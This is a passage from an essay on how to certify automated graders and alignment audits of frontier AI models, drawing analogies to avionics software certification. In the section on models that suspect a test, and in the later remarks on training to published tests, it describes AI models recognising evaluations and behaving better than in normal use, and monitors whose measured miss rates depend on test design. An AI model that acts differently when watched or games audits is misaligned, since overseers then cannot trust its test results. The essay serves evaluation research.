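A grader with a true miss rate of 10% can only pass the 10% test by luck. It would typically miss five faults out of 50, which supports a claim that it misses no more than 20%. Supporting a claim of 15% would take about 150 faults. Even a grader with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 faults, so a sensible company would make the grader considerably better than the claim or plan a larger test. The company also has to fix the number of faults in advance. If it adjusts the grader after each failure and reuses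 the same transcripts, the calculation no longer holds.

The faults must also be independent. Bloom can generate 50 transcripts by inventing ten scenarios and writing four variations of each. A grader that overlooks a lie in one version may well overlook it in all five, so the 50 transcripts may test it little more than ten independent faults would. A perfect score would then support only a claim that the grader misses at most 26% of faults, rather than the 6% that 50 independent faults would support.

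Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand across 12 behaviours, or about three per behaviour. Twenty-nine faults per behaviour would require 348 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, labelling them would take 116 hours, or about three working weeks, which is feasible for any company that trains frontier models.

Making the planted faults resemble real ones is harder. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test cases. Training-data screens have the same weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that harmful training data can pass a safety screen, so a good result on ordinary bad data is weak evidence that the screen will catch data designed to get through.

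Using several graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three judges that each missed 10% of faults independently would all miss the same fault only once in a thousand. But Gupta and colleagues found that their judge and the human raters sometimes disagreed about transcripts full of technical jargon, which could easily confuse all three judges at once.

A good grader also can't make up for a small audit. Suppose a model lies in one of every thousand conversations like those in the audit. A perfect grader that reads 362 independent transcripts has a 70% chance of finding no lies. If the grader misses 10% of lies, that chance rises only to 72%. The real odds of catching a lie should be better, because audit scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour. But for rare faults, the choice and number of scenarios matter much more than a few points of grader accuracy.

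### Models that suspect a test

Avionics software gives the same output in a laboratory as in flight if its inputs and timing are the same. But a language model may recognise a test from small clues and behave better than it would in normal use. If it does, the transcript contains no fault, so even a grader that catches every fault will report none.

Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri 2.0 by rewriting unrealistic scenarios and adding a program that makes the auditor rephrase anything implausible before the tested model reads it. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models stated that they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The researchers could only measure suspicions that a model wrote down, and they call realism "an open challenge". The changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour in the scenarios less obvious. Some models no longer noticed them, which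 made the audit less revealing in some cases.

Newer models make the problem worse. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings. A model can consider this without changing what it does, so 96% isn't the share of misleading results, which nobody knows. In the paper behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, says the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood".

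### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public attempt to build an argument on this kind of evidence is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It divides its case about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight claims. It argues in part that Anthropic's own tests would probably have revealed severe, widespread misalignment, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could help find mistakes but would hardly count as independent under DO-178C.

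In February, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment very low, and it later concluded that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the later conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

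An authority would have trouble giving credit on that basis. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, the argument weakens with each more capable model and has to rely more on the tests and monitors. METR (2026) had raised a related doubt earlier in the year, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the company mainly about how likely the tests were to detect misalignment in a model that might notice it was being tested.

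Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

### Could proof replace the tests?

Some researchers want to avoid this dependence on tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

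Formal proof is attractive here for the same reasons as in avionics, and it would also cover cases in which the AI has noticed that it is being observed. AI can now write long proofs, which weakens the objection that they are too expensive to produce.

Critics reply that the first two components are the real obstacle, because nobody can describe the world and all the ways of harming people precisely enough. For example, to prove that an AI assistant's medical advice never injures anyone, engineers would need a model of human bodies and of how people act on advice, including people who leave out an important symptom. If that model contained an error, the proof would still succeed but would be worthless. Researchers already face this problem on a small scale with collision-avoidance networks, where the individual properties they have proved fall well short of guaranteeing good collision avoidance.

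Supporters can answer that a specification doesn't have to define all harm. Engineers could prove that no command from an AI controlling a power station takes the temperature or pressure outside fixed limits. They could also prove that the software around an office assistant never sends a file to an address outside the company. These proofs would be valuable, but the second wouldn't show whether the assistant gives honest advice. The critics seem right about general-purpose models as a whole, but proof remains promising for systems with measurable limits and for the conventional software that restricts what a model can do.

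Others hope cheaper audits will help. Petri and Bloom are free, so a small developer could run them. If an audit took days instead of months, a regulator could reasonably require one for every new version. But developers can also train their models on whatever the audit measures. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. A rule based on a public tool would therefore need test scenarios that developers can't see beforehand.

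### Who could grant credit?

No authority oversees frontier models the way the FAA oversees aircraft software, and there are no agreed objectives for such an authority to apply. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating evaluation tools. Article 55 requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't set a maximum miss rate or specify how a provider should show that a tool works. UK AISI has the technical skill to judge a grader and tests models before release, but it is a research organisation and doesn't license models.

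Private auditors have gained experience and access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). These arrangements are voluntary, and their published terms cover access and publication but don't appear to set any standard for automated graders.

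Readers still have to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Confidentiality alone wouldn't prevent certification, since Esterel also kept its generator's source code private and let only the aviation authorities inspect it. But those authorities had published their objectives and could refuse approval, whereas METR can disclose that a company has withheld something but can't keep a model off the market.

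A body such as UK AISI could start by testing graders, without waiting for agreement on how dangerous the models are. It could keep a secret collection of planted faults, run each company's grader on them, publish the miss rates, and repeat the test whenever a grader changed. Buyers and regulators would then have a reason to trust one grader over another. Certification credit lets a developer skip required work, so the results could earn it only once a rule required the work that the grader replaces, such as reading transcripts.
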